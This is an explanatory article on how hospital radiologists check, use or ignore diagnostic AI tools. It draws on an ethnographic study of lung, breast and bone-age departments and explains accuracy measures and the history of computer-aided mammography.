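# How radiologists check, use and ignore diagnostic AI in hospitals

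## What do radiologists do, and what do AI tools add?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease, follow its course and guide treatment. Over the past decade, hospitals have given them a growing set of AI tools, such as software that marks a suspected cancer, estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton or moves an urgent scan up the queue. A radiologist still writes and signs the report in nearly every case, so the value of the software depends heavily on what the radiologist decides to do with its results.

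### From scan to report

A technologist takes the images, which go to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The PACS stores the images and displays them to radiologists. The examination appears on a worklist. A radiologist opens the examination, reads the ordering doctor's question, compares the new images with any older ones, and dictates a report.

Reading a scan combines finding, judging and measuring. On a chest scan of a long-time smoker, for example, the radiologist looks for anything abnormal, such as a nodule, which is a small rounded spot. It may be only 6 millimetres across and sit next to a blood vessel that looks much the same in cross-section. The radiologist then judges what the spot is, using its edges, density and position. It may be a scar, an infection or an early cancer. The radiologist also measures it, because doctors worry far more about a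 nodule that has grown since last year than one that has stayed the same. Some examinations are almost entirely measurement. For a bone-age reading, the radiologist uses an X-ray of a child's hand to estimate how mature the skeleton is, expressed as the age at which that maturity is typical.

Radiologists have an estimated average error rate of 3 to 5 percent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide, according to Knowable Magazine.

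How hard the work is depends partly on the type of image. In a plain X-ray, a beam passes through the body onto a detector. Bone stops more of the beam than lung does, and everything along the beam's path lands on one flat image, so a rib can hide a tumour. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, which a technologist takes while two plates press the breast flat. Cancers show up white on it, but so does dense healthy tissue. Most mammograms come from screening programmes for women without symptoms, and around 97% of the images are normal, according to a company figure in The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. European programmes have two readers look at every mammogram.

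CT (computed tomography) takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections from them. The ribs no longer hide the lung, but the radiologist has to scroll through many slices, sometimes hundreds.

### What the tools do

Software that marks findings came first and remains the most widely used kind, according to the review *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*. Regulators call it computer-assisted detection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, defines it in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as software that directs attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. A basic tool only circles or outlines a region. Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software, points out in its account of the field that such a tool does not grade how suspicious the region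 is.

Other software helps radiologists judge findings. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, gives the example of a program that helps doctors assess and characterise abnormal brain tissue on CT. Many products now combine both functions, marking a finding on the scan and giving it a score. Measuring tools return a number, such as a nodule's diameter or a bone age. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of how radiologists and software work together, describes how these tools can also line up old and new scans and point out what has changed.

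A triage tool flags scans that may show an urgent problem, such as bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Its official role in the US is narrow. *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, written for device makers, tells them to state that triage devices only flag and prioritise patients and are not meant to detect or diagnose disease. This distinction leaves the diagnosis with the radiologist, though it is a little artificial, since software can hardly flag a probable bleed without detecting something.

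A few AI tools report examinations without a radiologist. In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that can do this for clearly normal screening mammograms. Each remaining examination is still read by at least one radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

The tools also differ in when the radiologist sees the result. With what the FDA calls a "second reader" tool, the radiologist reads the images unaided before seeing the tool's marks. With a "concurrent" tool, the marks are available at any point during the reading. A triage flag appears before anyone has opened the scan. The order matters because a radiologist who has already formed a view can compare the marks with it. If the marks are on the screen from the start, the radiologist may never form an independent first opinion.

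One product can work at several of these points. According to the product register Grand Challenge, which relies on the vendor's information, Vara's software sorts mammograms before the reading and suggests report text during it. Afterwards, the software acts as a safety net by sending an alert if a radiologist has graded an examination as normal or harmless but the software's score is very high.

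### How a neural network learns, and why it gives no reasons

Most current tools run on a neural network, a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. The network takes in an image as a grid of brightness values, combines neighbouring values, combines the results again through many layers, and produces a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for the presence of cancer.

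The network's weights start out random, so its scores are useless at first. Developers then supply thousands of images, each labeled as showing cancer or not. A training program compares the network's scores with the labels, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. If training goes well, the network gives high scores to cancers and low scores to healthy tissue, even in images it wasn't trained on. The developers then choose a threshold, and the tool flags anything that scores above it.

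All the medical knowledge in the software comes from the labels, because nobody writes a description of a tumour into it. Some of those labels are opinions on which experts disagree.

This way of building a tool also explains why its results come without reasons. An engineer can print out every weight, but usually no single weight stands for "ragged edge" or "bigger than last year". The tool calculates a score, such as 0.87, from these weights, and the user can't see why it gave that result. This problem is called opacity.

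Doctors have overruled computers for decades, but the computers' warnings were easier to judge. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says doctors override roughly half of the warnings that hospital record systems give about dangerous drug combinations. Those warnings follow written rules, which a doctor can check against what she knows about the drugs and the patient. When an AI tool marks a lung scan without explanation, the radiologist has no rule to check. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the resulting doubt to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something" that the AI has picked up? Radiologists in three departments of one US hospital dealt with that doubt in very different ways.

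An opaque tool can still help because software and people tend to miss different things. Langlotz describes a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of the nodules on chest CT, compared with 90% for radiologists. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool would miss 50 and the radiologist 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 5 of the same nodules. Real misses probably overlap more, because faint nodules are hard for everyone to detect. Even the smaller gain depends on the radiologist keeping the tool's correct marks and rejecting the wrong ones, often with little evidence beyond the image.

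### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a case. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people.

Because of this trade-off, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes a tool's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at each threshold. The area equals the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

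Readers can reach a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans for significant cancer. With AI assistance, the readers reached an AUC of 0.916. At the reported cut-off, their sensitivity was 96.8% but their specificity was only 50.1%, so they raised a false alarm on about half of the cases without significant cancer.

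A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely this flag is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease. It depends on the tool and also on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people who come for the scan:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

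Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 6 of them have cancer. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 5 of the 6, but it also flags a tenth of the 994 healthy women, about 99, so only about 5% of its flags are correct. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 women have cancer, the same tool flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy women, so half of its flags are correct.

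| Cancers per 1,000 people | Cancers flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 5 | about 99 | about 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

At screening prevalence, better sensitivity hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. A tool that caught all 6 cancers would still be right on fewer than 6% of its flags, whereas raising specificity from 90% to 95% would nearly double the share, to about 10%. A radiologist who dismissed every flag from the tool in the example would be right about 19 times out of 20, but would also dismiss every cancer it had found.

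Langlotz said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check whether each detection is true.

Many experiments resemble the bottom row of the table, even though it looks unrealistic. Cancer is so rare in screening that a study using ordinary cases would need a very large number of them, so researchers add cases with disease. In one chest X-ray study described in the same review, 60 of the 120 images contained malignant nodules. The FDA permits this enrichment but warns that readers will probably perform differently than they would in ordinary practice. A radiologist used to flags that are right nine times in ten is in a very different position from one who sees nineteen false flags for every true one.

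A tool's sensitivity is also not the same as the sensitivity of a radiologist who uses it. To measure the radiologist's sensitivity, the FDA recommends studies in which several radiologists read cases with and without the software. If they read the same cases in separate sessions, it advises waiting at least four weeks between sessions so that memory does not distort the comparison. The agency notes that the result can depend on details such as the number and shape of the software's marks and how close they are to the abnormality.

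### How widely hospitals use AI in 2026

By the end of June 2026, the FDA's public list held 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Counting successive versions of the same product only once leaves 878 radiology devices. Some of the radiology devices are scanners with built-in AI that sharpens the picture or positions the patient but gives the radiologist no separate finding to weigh. Only 86 entries fall under the code for triage tools.

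A device can be authorized without any hospital using it. The UK has unusually complete figures on use because the Royal College of Radiologists surveys the clinical director of every radiology department. Its *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. AI helped radiologists identify features on scans in 58% of departments and drafted reports in 11%.

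A department can presumably count as a user if it uses a single tool, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much an individual radiologist uses AI from day to day. The teleradiology company Everlight Radiology surveyed 708 radiologists in 50 countries, and 57% said they did not use AI routinely, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*.

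## What did radiologists in three departments of one hospital do with AI results?

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe how they observed radiologists working with AI in three departments of a large teaching hospital in an American city, which they give the pseudonym Urbanside. Lung radiologists went back to the scan to examine the AI's findings and often revised their own judgments. Breast radiologists dismissed most of the AI's marks on their mammograms, and the radiologists who assessed children's bone age seldom changed their first estimate.

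### How the researchers worked

Lebovitz and her two co-authors are business school researchers who study technology and organisations. Their fieldwork in the hospital began in January 2019. They observed radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months and took notes on more than 1,000 cases in which a radiologist formed a diagnosis. The 40 radiologists they followed were all either licensed doctors or senior fellows, who are doctors at the end of their specialist training. They also held 33 interviews, 12 formal and 21 short conversations during work or breaks, and read technical papers, regulatory filings and vendors' documents on the tools.

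Urbanside trains students and young doctors, so its radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud, and the observers could record that reasoning as well as the radiologists' actions. The team also watched readings without AI, some during technical outages, to learn how radiologists normally make each diagnosis.

The researchers built their categories from the notes as they went along, a method social scientists call grounded theory. Because the paper's concepts come from the same cases that illustrate them, the study is a good source of ideas about how radiologists use AI but only a weak test of them.

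The AI tools in all three departments used neural networks, had good published results, and gave no reasons for their outputs. None continued to learn while in use, because US regulators approve a fixed version. In every department, radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI result. Staff in all three were well disposed towards new technology, including AI, so enthusiasm alone does not explain why the lung radiologists differed from the others.

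### Lung scans: circles on a CT

A lung nodule appears on CT as a small white circle, but a single scan may contain hundreds of white circles that are ordinary tissue or bone. Urbanside's chest radiologists first scrolled through 5-millimetre slices for an overview, then through 1-millimetre slices for detail. A white circle that continued along a path from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that vanished abruptly was probably a nodule. The radiologists also changed the image's contrast, which they call windowing, to make different kinds of tissue easier to tell apart.

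Even after all this, the radiologists were often unsure. A doctor phoned one of them, Dr. E in the paper, to ask about a possible nodule. Dr. E looked, hesitated, and asked whether she could call back. After a closer look, she decided that the spot was nearly as dark as fat but probably was a nodule. "Sometimes I'm like, 'Am I going crazy?'" she told the doctor. The radiologists worried even more about nodules they hadn't noticed, for instance in lung tissue behind the ribs.

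Once the radiologists had found a nodule, they had less trouble deciding whether it might be cancer, because they had fairly explicit criteria. They measured it against a 5-millimetre standard and looked for growth. Dr. J was satisfied that a 3-millimetre nodule was benign when she found that it had been the same size five years earlier.

The radiologist used the AI tool only after this work. The department had bought it several years earlier as an addition to its CT software, and the vendor had updated it many times since. When the radiologist clicked an icon, the display jumped to the first result, a circle around a place on the scan.

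When the radiologist and the tool had found the same thing, or both had found nothing, the radiologist finished the report quickly and felt more confident about it. Nobody checked further in these cases, so the extra confidence was justified only to the extent that the tool and the radiologist tend to miss different nodules.

In most of the cases the team observed, however, the radiologist's and the tool's results differed. Sometimes the tool had not marked a nodule that the radiologist had found. More often it had circled places that the radiologist had not flagged, and the radiologists couldn't see why. Dr. V wondered how the tool could know "that this is a nodule, but this isn't".

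To judge an AI result, the radiologists went back to the scan. They zoomed in on the circled area and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices. They changed the contrast to study the spot's size, shape and density, and they opened earlier scans to see whether it had changed. Lebovitz and colleagues call such steps "AI interrogation practices", meaning the things experts do to relate an AI result to their own judgment before they accept or overrule it.

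Dr. T had finished his own analysis of a CT when the AI tool displayed three nodules he had not flagged, which puzzled him. He examined each location on the CT, overruled the tool on one nodule and added the other two to his findings.

Radiologists could also reject an AI result after checking it. Dr. F looked into two unexpected circles and found that they marked parts of the bones around the chest, which can resemble nodules. He left them out and was more confident in his diagnosis than before.

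Dr. T checked the tissue inside the circles but had no access to the calculation that had put them there. He accepted two of them after looking at the CT again and seeing nodules, but he learned nothing about whether the tool had reached its result in a sensible way. Circles like these can be very useful for showing a radiologist where to look. They don't help with a spot that remains ambiguous after a second look, or help the radiologist predict when the next circle will be wrong.

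The chest radiologists still valued the tool. Dr. W, who had moved from a hospital without one, called it "mission-critical". When the results failed to load for one patient, Dr. V messaged the technician, called when she got no answer, and started another case while she waited. After learning the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI.

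Radiologists elsewhere describe a similar routine. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-ray software, several say they read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the film to compare. One with 18 years of experience says she investigates further if the software flags a different spot from the one that concerned her. These are the radiologists' own descriptions, and the study did not observe them at work.

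### How often did the lung radiologists change their minds?

*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, gives a noticeably different account. It covers 34 radiologists and more than 500 diagnostic decisions, about a third of which involved AI. Lebovitz grouped the chest and breast departments together and wrote that the AI's marks made radiologists in both pause briefly and reconsider, but rarely changed the diagnosis in a meaningful way. The radiologists assessed each flagged area quickly and usually concluded that it was a false alarm.

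Both papers quote a remark by one chest radiologist. In the 2019 version, she says that she always checks the tool but takes it "with a grain of salt" because it marks things that are entirely normal, then adds that once in a while it picks up something she had looked at and ignored. The 2022 paper quotes only the second half, as a sign of how much she values the tool. A tool can be wrong most of the time and still be worth consulting, but the full remark makes her sound much less impressed.

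The later paper covers about twice as many cases, and the researchers had more time to analyse them, so they may have noticed a difference that wasn't clear at first. The later paper also counts only licensed doctors and senior fellows, whereas the 34 radiologists in the earlier one included eight residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. If anything, this change makes the shift harder to explain, because Lebovitz had described the trainees as consulting the marks more earnestly. The 2022 paper reports that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

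Neither paper gives the number of circles the chest radiologists examined or the number of reports they changed as a result. The 2022 paper uses the word "regularly", which could mean one case in three or one in thirty. The contrast between the lung and breast departments is therefore based on the observers' judgment and on cases such as Dr. T's. The contrast is plausible, and the observers spent a long time watching, but its size is unknown.

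### Mammograms: stars and triangles

A breast radiologist at Urbanside typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day, spending an average of less than three minutes on each. For each patient, she had four flat images and four three-dimensional ones, showing each breast from the side and from above. She zoomed in on each region, scrolled through the three-dimensional views several times and compared the left breast with the right. Dr. C said that searching for tiny early cancers was like looking for a snowball in a snowstorm.

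The breast radiologists agonised more over what to do about an odd finding than over spotting it. Dr. C once noticed a small grey oval. Its sharp edges, its unchanged appearance over several years and the lack of risk factors in the patient's history all pointed to harmless tissue. She still called the woman back for more tests because she couldn't bring herself to ignore it. Dr. L recommended a biopsy of an area that looked mostly benign because a genetic test had just shown that the patient was at increased risk of breast cancer.

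The breast department's AI tool, like the one for lung scans, was an add-on to the vendor's imaging software. Radiologists could click once to overlay shapes on the mammogram. A star marked a mass, a triangle marked calcifications, and a plus sign marked both. Calcifications are flecks of calcium that are usually harmless but can be an early sign of cancer. The tool gave no further information.

In the large majority of cases the team observed, these marks did not match the radiologist's own findings. The tool occasionally missed an area she considered abnormal, but far more often it marked areas she did not consider abnormal. Dr. C could not work out why it had marked some calcifications and not others, since they all looked identical to her. To Dr. K, one marked patch looked just like the normal tissue elsewhere in the image.

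The radiologist usually glanced at the marked area and moved on. Dr. G said that she "blows off" a great many of the results, because the tool picks up every normal scar and every calcification that has not changed for years. Dr. Z dismissed a mark because she had already seen the mass on images from a couple of years before. Radiologists dismissed such marks because they had often considered the area already, and the mark, a star with no explanation, gave them nothing new to consider.

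A missing mark carried even less weight. Dr. I said that if an area concerned her, she could not decide against a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

Some of the breast radiologists thought the tool might help with very dense breast tissue, where small calcifications are hard to find. Dr. B admitted that it detected them better than she did, but said it also marked all kinds of calcifications that didn't matter. Dr. K said it helped nobody and gave her an extra step.

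Some of her colleagues occasionally skipped the step. A senior breast radiologist told Lebovitz that she did not always press the button when she was in a rush, and that this was probably not appropriate. Another said that if she followed up everything the tool marked, her specificity would be "down in the basement", meaning that she would send many healthy women for further tests.

### Bone age: a number in years and months

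Paediatric radiologists at Urbanside thought their task, judging the maturity of a child's skeleton, was easier. One told Lebovitz that anyone with a high school education could do it. The assessment helps doctors decide whether a child who is growing slowly or entering puberty late needs daily injections of growth hormone. The radiologist compares one X-ray of the child's hand and wrist with an atlas of standard X-rays, one for each year of age, and looks for the closest match, giving more weight to some bones than to others. She then uses a table of standard deviations to work out whether the result is normal for the child's actual age. A radiologist might do seven or eight of these assessments in a day, among 40 to 50 other examinations.

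The department had high hopes for its AI tool, which a research institution had developed and the hospital installed in 2018. The software analysed each X-ray before a radiologist opened the case, and it entered its result in the draft report. The result was a bone age, such as 6 years 4 months, and the word "normal" or "abnormal".

The tool's bone age roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases. In the published studies the tool matched radiologists in more than 95% of test cases, but those studies compared verdicts of "normal" and "abnormal", and two people can differ on a child's bone age and still agree on the verdict. Lebovitz describes a case of this kind, in which the patient was 18. The radiologist saw that the patient's growth plates had closed completely, while the atlas's image for that age still showed them faintly, so he put the bone age at 19. The tool estimated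 17 years 4 months. He checked the atlas again, kept his estimate, and remarked that the result was normal either way.

The disagreement also comes partly from the different units. The estimate of someone who matches X-rays to whole years will nearly always differ by a few months from that of a tool that reports in months.

Dr. D's case shows what usually happened when the difference was larger. She compared the width of the gaps between a boy's finger bones with the images in the atlas, and put his bone age between 8 and 9. The tool's estimate was between 9 and 10, and closer to 10. "Now I'm going to try to find why it said that," she said, and went back to the X-ray and the atlas. She found nothing new, decided that the tool was overestimating, and stayed with 8 or 9.

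Lebovitz and colleagues do not count this as interrogating the AI. Dr. D had tried to understand the result, but she could only repeat the comparison she had just made, with the same picture and the same book. The tool had given her one number for the whole hand, so she had no marked spot to examine and didn't know which bones had influenced the number. She suggested to a colleague that the tool might rely on the wrist bones, which she would have given less weight. The colleague asked whether it used them at all, and neither of them knew.

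The bone-age radiologists often questioned their tool. They wondered who had supplied the training data and whether those people were specialists, and sometimes whether they themselves were reading bone ages badly. But they had no way to use these doubts to check a particular child's result, and in the cases the team observed, they did not interrogate the AI's results. Their department is therefore not an example of experts who examined an AI's findings and judged them inadequate.

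According to Lebovitz, the radiologists changed the tool's figure in more than 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years. This is the only count of overruled results in either paper, but it doesn't show how often radiologists ignored the tool, because one who ignored it and one who moved halfway towards its figure would both have changed the number in the report. Some radiologists did move towards the tool's figure. In the earlier paper's version of her case, Dr. D mentions that she sometimes changes her mind after seeing the tool's result, though she didn't this time.

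The tool had one unplanned effect on the department's reports. Before it arrived, the radiologists reported whole years, or wrote that a child was between two of them. Afterwards, some began to report months as well. When one radiologist dictated "13 years and 4 months", Lebovitz asked how she had arrived at that, and she replied that she had been doing it since the AI started doing it. Others refused, including one who said she knew what 10 years and 11 years looked like but had no idea what 10 years and 1 month looked like. The software seldom changed the radiologists' judgments, but it changed how some of them expressed those judgments, and it may have made their reports look more precise than their method was.

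### Engaged and unengaged augmentation

Management researchers call it "augmentation" when a person and a machine work on a task together, and "automation" when the machine does it alone. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the term "augmentation" lumps together two very different situations.

In engaged augmentation, experts weigh the AI result, which may change their judgment, and then agree with it, overrule it or combine it with their own view. Overruling counts as engagement if the expert has thought about the result first, so Dr. T was as engaged with the circle he rejected as with the two he accepted. In unengaged augmentation, experts open the AI result but ignore it or accept it without reflection. The researchers put "augmentation" in quotation marks here because the AI result hasn't augmented the experts' judgment.

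The line between interrogating the tool and ignoring it is less sharp than the terms imply. The researchers classed it as interrogation when Dr. F quickly examined two circles and dismissed them as bits of bone, but as ignoring the tool when Dr. G glanced at a mark and dismissed it as an old scar. The two moments might look much the same on video. The researchers were judging a pattern over many cases, in particular whether a department's radiologists routinely looked closely and were willing to change their minds. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody could reliably sort individual cases from the definition alone.

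The study claims that unengaged augmentation is "much closer to automation". This is clearly right when a radiologist accepts every result without thinking. She signs the report, but the software has made the decision, and nobody has done the human check that patients and regulators rely on.

The claim fits Urbanside's breast and bone-age departments much less well. Radiologists there mostly ignored the AI, so the decision remained theirs. Without the software, most of their diagnoses would have been the same and they would have finished a little sooner. This is closer to working without AI than to automation. But in both blind acceptance and blind rejection, the expert never compares the AI's judgment with their own, and so learns nothing from the difference. The researchers stress this loss of learning, and grouping the two behaviors together makes sense in that respect.

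Using the AI tools took extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases, because the radiologists had to deal with results they couldn't explain. Vendors sell such tools as time-savers, and the researchers warn that managers who believe this may cut the time allowed for each case. Hurried radiologists may then stop looking at the evidence behind a result. The researchers expect this risk to be greater in hospitals with fewer resources than Urbanside, which had leading specialists and strict accountability, but they didn't study such a hospital.

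Experts who regularly change their judgments to match AI results may also adopt the AI's errors. The study doesn't report whether the two nodules Dr. T added to his findings were real.

### Was it a mistake to ignore the marks?

The researchers did not measure the accuracy of any AI tool in use at Urbanside. They cite published research in which the lung and breast tools found cancers at rates similar to those of radiologists. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview and observation studies, nevertheless reports that only the lung radiologists engaged with AI "despite high accuracy of all AI tools in the study". Summaries like this encourage readers to see the lung radiologists as careful and the breast radiologists as careless. Managers in the same hospital were also piloting AI tools that year, as Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021)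 describe, but the "Breast Mammo tool" in those pilots was a different product from the one that put stars and triangles on the daily mammograms.

In one breast case, a radiologist had called a woman back because of a spot on her mammogram. A week later Dr. L opened the original image and saw that the AI had not marked the spot. She then read the new images and judged it benign. The first radiologist might have spared the woman a second visit by paying attention to the missing mark. There may have been more such cases, since radiologists often recorded a benign result after extra imaging. But Dr. L's verdict was only another opinion, and only the woman's health over the following years could show whether it was right. A fair test would also have to include spots that the AI left unmarked and that turned out to be cancer.

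The radiologists' own experience can't settle the matter either. Suppose a breast radiologist reads 100 mammograms a day with the imaginary screening tool described earlier, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer. If she has already spotted nine out of ten of the cancers it flags, the tool will find about a dozen a year that she missed. That is only one every 18 or 19 working days, among more than 180 false alarms, so she would have good reason to say that it hardly ever helps. If she dismissed the correct flags along with the false ones, she might not learn of her mistake for years.

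## Why did only the lung radiologists check the AI's findings?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may determine whether experts question an AI result: whether the tool can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence their equipment lets them consult. They proposed these for later research and did not test them. Their descriptions of the three departments allow a rough test, but three departments are too few to separate the factors' effects.

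| | Lung | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' main doubt | Have I missed a nodule? | Is this finding malignant? | Little doubt |
| What the tool gave them | A circle around a spot | A shape on a spot | One age for the whole hand |
| Time | Strong pressure, no figure given | Under 3 minutes per patient | 7 or 8 readings a day among 40 to 50 other examinations |
| Other evidence | Many CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, medical history, sometimes ultrasound or MRI | One X-ray and an atlas |
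| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot | Dismissed the mark | Kept their own estimate |

### Which doubts can a mark settle?

The first factor is partly circular, because the lower uncertainty that is meant to explain the lung radiologists' checking was partly a result of it. In all three departments, an unexplained result at first made the radiologists less certain. The lung radiologists became more certain again because they went back to the scan and checked. A better version of the idea is that radiologists check a result when it bears on what they are unsure about and a closer look could settle the matter.

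The lung radiologists were most afraid of overlooking something. Dr. Y ended one search with "Hopefully I'm not missing anything", and Dr. J told students that perhaps a tenth of missed cancers had shown up in only one view. The AI can address that fear by circling a spot the radiologist hasn't considered. If she sees a nodule there, she knows to measure it and compare it with an older scan. Dr. F said he knew his limitations and that the tool was worth the extra time because it would make nodules stand out a little better.

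The breast radiologists struggled most with deciding what to do about an abnormal finding, which Dr. Z said took "much more discerning" than detecting it. Dr. G said that she and her colleagues could not always tell a harmless cyst from a solid mass. The tool was little help with this. It put a star on spots it classified as malignant but gave no grade or reason, so the radiologist had nothing to weigh against the spot's edges or the patient's history. Dr. H complained that the tool "just points an area out and leaves you to figure it out".

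The difference in fit is only a matter of degree. The breast radiologists also worried about missing faint early cancers, and a mark could have helped them find these, as some of them said about very dense breasts. If fit alone explained the difference in checking, the breast radiologists should have taken the marks more seriously when searching for abnormalities, even if the marks were useless for judging what they found.

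The bone-age radiologists started with the least doubt. Dr. O did not think the assessment was "a very sophisticated thing". The tool created doubt, which gave them a strong motive to investigate. But as Dr. D's case showed, a motive is not enough if the radiologist has no way to investigate.

A colleague's advice usually addresses a radiologist's doubt better than an AI tool's opinion does, because the radiologist has asked for it. At Urbanside, radiologists consulted one another when they were unusually unsure of a case, and they could question the answer. The AI tools gave an opinion on every case, including the easy ones. This difference may partly explain why radiologists in a survey cited by *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* viewed a second reading by a colleague more favourably than a single reading with software.

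### Time for a second look

The time-pressure explanation fits the breast department best. A 2003 test of older mammography software, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, reported an average of 2.8 marks per case. If the Urbanside tool placed that many, a radiologist who spent half a minute on each would use nearly half of her three minutes. Dr. L said evaluating the AI's results was "not worth my time."

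But the lung radiologists were also overstretched, and they still examined the circles. Lebovitz and her co-authors give no time per scan for the lung department, so we can't tell how much spare time it had compared with the other departments. Haste also doesn't explain what happened in the bone-age department, where Dr. D took the time for a second look.

The effect of time is easier to see in UK hospitals that used Veye Lung Nodules, a tool that finds and measures nodules on chest CT. For *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, Farič, Hinder and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who used or managed the tool. One doctor in specialist training said that when on call, if the result had not arrived, "I'm not going to sit about and wait for it". At Urbanside, Dr. V did chase up a missing result, but she could work on another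 case in the meantime.

Small amounts of effort also affect whether radiologists use a tool. A consultant in the UK study said that earlier software required radiologists to open a separate program, type in the patient's name or number, find the scan, start the analysis and review the output. They often didn't bother. The newer tool puts its results into the PACS automatically, and radiologists readily adopted it.

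Even a convenient AI tool can slow radiologists down. The review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* describes a lung-nodule experiment in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 56.6% to 61.6% with AI, but they needed 43 seconds longer. A radiologist who believes that AI improves detection may gladly take the extra time. Radiologists under time pressure have to choose what to examine, and their choice depends on what they expect to find.

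### How much else there was to look at

The third factor explains well why the bone-age radiologists didn't check the AI's findings. A lung radiologist who doubts a spot the AI has circled can follow it through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and open last year's scan, and each step may show her something new. A bone-age radiologist has only one X-ray and a book of reference images to compare it with.

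Access to other evidence does not explain the breast department's behavior well. The breast radiologists arguably had more kinds of evidence than the lung radiologists did, including earlier mammograms, the patient's history and sometimes ultrasound or MRI, but a mark from the AI seldom prompted them to go back to it.

Chest X-rays suggest that radiologists don't need rich images to check an AI's findings either. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, radiologists reported using AI results for 82.5% of the chest X-rays they dealt with in a day, compared with 45.9% for other doctors. "Using" a result may mean only glancing at it. But the chest X-ray readers quoted earlier from *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust* said they went back to the film to compare, and a chest X-ray is a flat image, like a hand X-ray. Their software pointed to a place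 on the image, which Urbanside's bone-age tool did not do. That difference may have mattered more than the shortage of images.

### Had the breast radiologists learned that most marks were false?

A simpler explanation is that the breast radiologists had checked the marks for years, found that they were nearly always wrong, and stopped. Lebovitz and her co-authors offer some support for this. They attribute the department's low opinion of the tool to years spent on unexplained results, and report that the radiologists dismissed marks as "false positives". *Breast Imaging*, an account of how one breast centre manages its diagnostic technology, also notes that radiologists lose confidence in such software when they have to keep rejecting its false marks.

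The FDA approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, but in 2001 US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

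Urbanside's tool appears to come from this line of products. Lebovitz and colleagues say in an endnote that the research on the tool's accuracy led the US government in 2003 to make insurers pay for such tools. If so, at least part of the evidence that the tool "matched" radiologists predates the neural networks it was running in 2019.

Early tests showed why people wanted the software and why it annoyed them. The 2003 test used 120 sets of mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal. In 31 of these cases, the woman was diagnosed with cancer before her next screening. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also put marks on 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. When 19 radiologists read the cases with the software, they recognised cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, compared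 with 16.9% without it.

The benefit was much harder to find in ordinary practice. A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced the software during that time. With it, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more had a biopsy, according to the US National Institutes of Health release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The software had no clear effect on the early detection of breast cancer. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer it marked.

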